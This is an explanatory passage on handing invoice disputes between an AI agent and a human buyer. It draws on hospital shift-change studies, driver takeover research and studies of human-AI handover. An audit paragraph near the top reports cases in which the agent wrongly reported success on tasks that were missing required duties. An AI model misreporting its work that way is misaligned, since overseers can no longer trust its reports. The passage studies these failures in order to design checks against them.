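| Nothing beyond the task itself | 58.9% | $68.82 |
| A contract, with a check of each action | 62.1% | $47.06 |
| A contract and a complete plan | 65.4% | $45.25 |
| A contract, a complete plan and a check of the whole plan before any real change | 70.8% | $38.80 |

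An audit of samples from these runs found the contracts mostly accurate. All 50 settled choices were correct, and none of 50 approved plans led to a change without evidence. The software blocked 2 of 43 rejected plans unnecessarily. The contracts included 62 of the 68 changes the tasks still required. Freezing a contract doesn't protect duties missing from it. Later checks stopped four of the six omissions, but the other two ended with the agent wrongly reporting success.

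Deng and colleagues did not test their method with human receivers, so applying it to Keller is an inference. The list of open duties carries over most easily. The harness can write it before Keller starts and keep the invoice open until there is a payment number or credit note for the $1,150 and a message telling Norwell the result. It would make no sense to require a complete plan from Keller before she picks up the phone. The settled choices are also less binding on a person. The method preserves earlier commitments whether or not they were wise, but a company often brings in a person because an earlier choice may have been wrong. Keller should be able to reopen a settled choice by giving a reason that goes into the history.

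### Evidence from hospital shift changes

The best evidence on handoffs between people comes from hospitals, where doctors pass on their patients at the end of a shift. Starmer, Spector and colleagues studied I-PASS, a handoff program for resident physicians (doctors in training), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014). The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

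The researchers measured errors at nine children's hospital programs in the United States and Canada for six months before the handoff program and six months after, covering 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which suggests that the hospitals weren't simply treating healthier patients or recording less. Spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

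The study had no control group. The nurses who collected the data knew which period they were in, though the physicians who classified the incidents did not. Medication errors, the largest category, did not fall significantly. Error rates also did not fall significantly at three of the nine hospitals, although handoffs improved at all of them. The program also included workshops, practice sessions, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so how much the headings contributed is unknown.

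Later results are more mixed. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 handoffs and found that the notes were still better after 18 months in eight of nine respects, but that outcomes such as readmissions did not differ significantly. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* says it is still an open question how well the program lasts among more experienced physicians.

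Doctors on a ward expect a handoff at the end of every shift, know the routine and can question each other, whereas Keller gets an invoice from software, without warning, between other jobs. The 23% therefore can't be used to estimate how many payment errors a note would prevent. It still seems likely that a fixed format takes little extra time and that the receiver should repeat the task back. When Keller accepts, she could write one sentence, such as "I'll find out who ordered the freight and answer Norwell by Friday." If a buyer wrote only "looks odd", the reply would immediately show that they thought the agent wanted an opinion.

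### Taking over after not paying attention

Keller has also had no reason to think about this invoice for days. Drivers of partly automated cars face a similar problem when they stop watching the road and then have to take the wheel. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 drivers take back control when nothing was urgent. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Those who had been doing something else, such as reading a newspaper, took longer.

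Drivers who take over from an automated car can have control before they are ready to drive well. Merat, Jamson, Lai and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, used a simulator to study drivers who resumed control either at regular intervals or after looking away from the road. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, from a British driverless car project, reports that those drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds at 70 miles per hour to steer stably, during which a car travels about three-quarters of a mile. The review also describes an earlier experiment in which drivers responded immediately to the signal to take over but braked less effectively because they were less aware of what was happening around them.

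The seconds don't matter in an office. Keller gets a written explanation, which a driver doesn't, and can safely take the time to read it twice. But there is probably the same gap between responding and understanding. Keller may click "accept" within a minute and still know almost nothing about the dispute, so acceptance shows only who has the task. If Norwell phones just then, Keller should feel free to say she will call back.

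### Early and late handoffs

Researchers on driving have studied in detail how much warning people need before they take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that drivers take over better when they have more time than they strictly need, but worse when the warning comes much too early. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Most drivers respond quickly and a few take far longer, so a system designed for the average driver will give the slow ones too little time.

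For the invoice, this suggests counting back from the due date using a slow response time rather than a typical one. Suppose Keller usually accepts a task within four hours, but one time in ten she takes two working days, and a freight dispute takes one more working day to settle. The agent must then offer her the invoice by Wednesday to be reasonably sure of meeting Monday's deadline.

Handing over early spends a person's time on disputes that the agent might have settled. Handing over late means that the person gets a harder problem, with a supplier who has already received three unhelpful emails. Let *q* be the chance that the agent would settle the dispute if it kept trying, *a* the minutes a person needs if they get it now, and *b* the minutes they need if they get it after the agent has failed. Waiting costs (1 − *q*)*b* minutes on average, so the agent should hand over now if

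*a* < (1 − *q*) × *b*

If a dispute takes a person 20 minutes when handed over immediately and 50 minutes after the agent has tried and failed, the agent should try first only if its chance of success is above 60%. With 100 such disputes a month, handing them all over immediately takes 2,000 minutes of people's time. If the agent tries first, people spend 1,250 minutes if it settles 75 of the disputes and 3,000 if it settles only 40. If failure also brings a late fee, the agent's chance of success has to be higher than 60% to justify trying.

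These figures are invented, but the study by KC and Budathoki gives some support to the idea that tasks get harder to take over as work proceeds. When the first agent had already failed a test and tried a fix, Qwen agents that took over with only the files needed a median of 122 logged actions and results, compared with 99 across all handoff points. Those tasks may have been harder from the start. Information from the first agent also helped most at that point, so a late handoff needs a better note.

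A fall in handoffs doesn't by itself show that an agent is improving, because an agent that never gave up would have none. OpenAI says that the agent on its own phone support line resolves 75% of issues without a person, and that one round of improvements cut handoffs by 15 percentage points in ten days. More importantly, it says the agent meets or exceeds its quality benchmarks for frontline staff. Besides counting handoffs, a company should track how long people spend on the tasks they receive and how close to the deadline they receive them.

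### Giving the task back

Keller calls Norwell, and they agree to split the freight charge. The company will pay $575, and Norwell will issue a credit note for the other $575. She then gives the invoice back to the agent for payment.

The agent has no record of the call. If it continued from its old plan, it might request the finance manager's approval for $1,150. The harness should therefore keep the invoice from returning to the agent until Keller has recorded what she decided, what she did outside the system, and what she promised and to whom. The agent then starts a new run, reads the changed record and prepares a new payment of $575, which needs its own approval and idempotency key.

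Some software can collect part of this automatically. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) describes CowPilot, a web agent that takes in the history of the user's actions in the browser when it resumes. A phone call leaves no such history, so Keller has to take notes on the call.

What a person writes when handing a task back may be wrong. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, had 13 people work on a simulated hospital task under time pressure and then write a report for a successor. The reports often contained misremembered names and places. Software combined each report with the system's log to produce a new report. By the researchers' estimate, the new report would have saved a successor more than three times as much searching as the original, and it contained about a third of the misinformation. The log alone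 contained almost no errors but lacked information that only the person had. No successor used the reports, and the researchers had deliberately kept conversations out of the log, which probably made the human reports look more necessary.

The combination still makes sense for invoices. The harness can check Keller's entry against the mailbox and the payment system, and label anything it can't confirm as her statement. Following up on Norwell's credit note, for example, stays an open duty until the note arrives. Keller should also have room for free text. In the study by Bishop and colleagues, about a third of what people wrote was advice and warnings, such as which problems to tackle first, rather than facts about the task. Keller might add that Norwell prefers to settle disputes by phone.

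While Keller holds the invoice, the agent may read about it but not act on it. The payment and email tools should check who holds the invoice before every action, because a run that began before the handoff may still be active. The rule applies to each task separately, so the agent can keep paying Norwell's other invoices unless the dispute involves something the invoices share, such as the bank account. People and agents can sometimes work on the same thing at once, as when they edit a draft together, but payments are poorly suited to this because neither side can undo the other's work.

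### Signs that handoffs are failing

An invoice that keeps changing hands is the easiest failure to find, because the history lists every holder. It is normal for an invoice to come back with a new decision or receipt. If it has gone back and forth twice without either, the agent and the buyer probably each think the other should decide. The harness should then send it to Marsh, who can decide the case and add the missing rule to the job description.

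Repeated work is harder to see in the record. Keller may ask Norwell for a delivery slip that the agent already has, or look up an order that the agent has checked. This usually happens because the note was missing, too long or not believable. Bishop and colleagues cite earlier research on workplaces without handover sheets, where one chief executive complained that employees "keep solving the problems over and over again during shifts." The operator can look for repeated requests for the same document and ask the people who made them what they couldn't find in the note.

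Sometimes a supplier gets two replies, such as one from Keller promising $575 and one from the agent refusing to pay any freight. This happens when the agent can still send email after the handoff or when a message was already waiting to go out. The harness should cancel unsent messages when it offers Keller the task. If two replies go out, Keller should call the supplier and say which one counts, since a third email might add to the confusion.

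When nobody accepts an offer, it was often sent to a shared mailbox. A daily list of offers still open after one working day will catch these if it goes to a named person. If the same buyer lets many offers lapse, the buyer may be overloaded rather than careless, and Marsh will have to find someone else or let the agent hand over fewer invoices.
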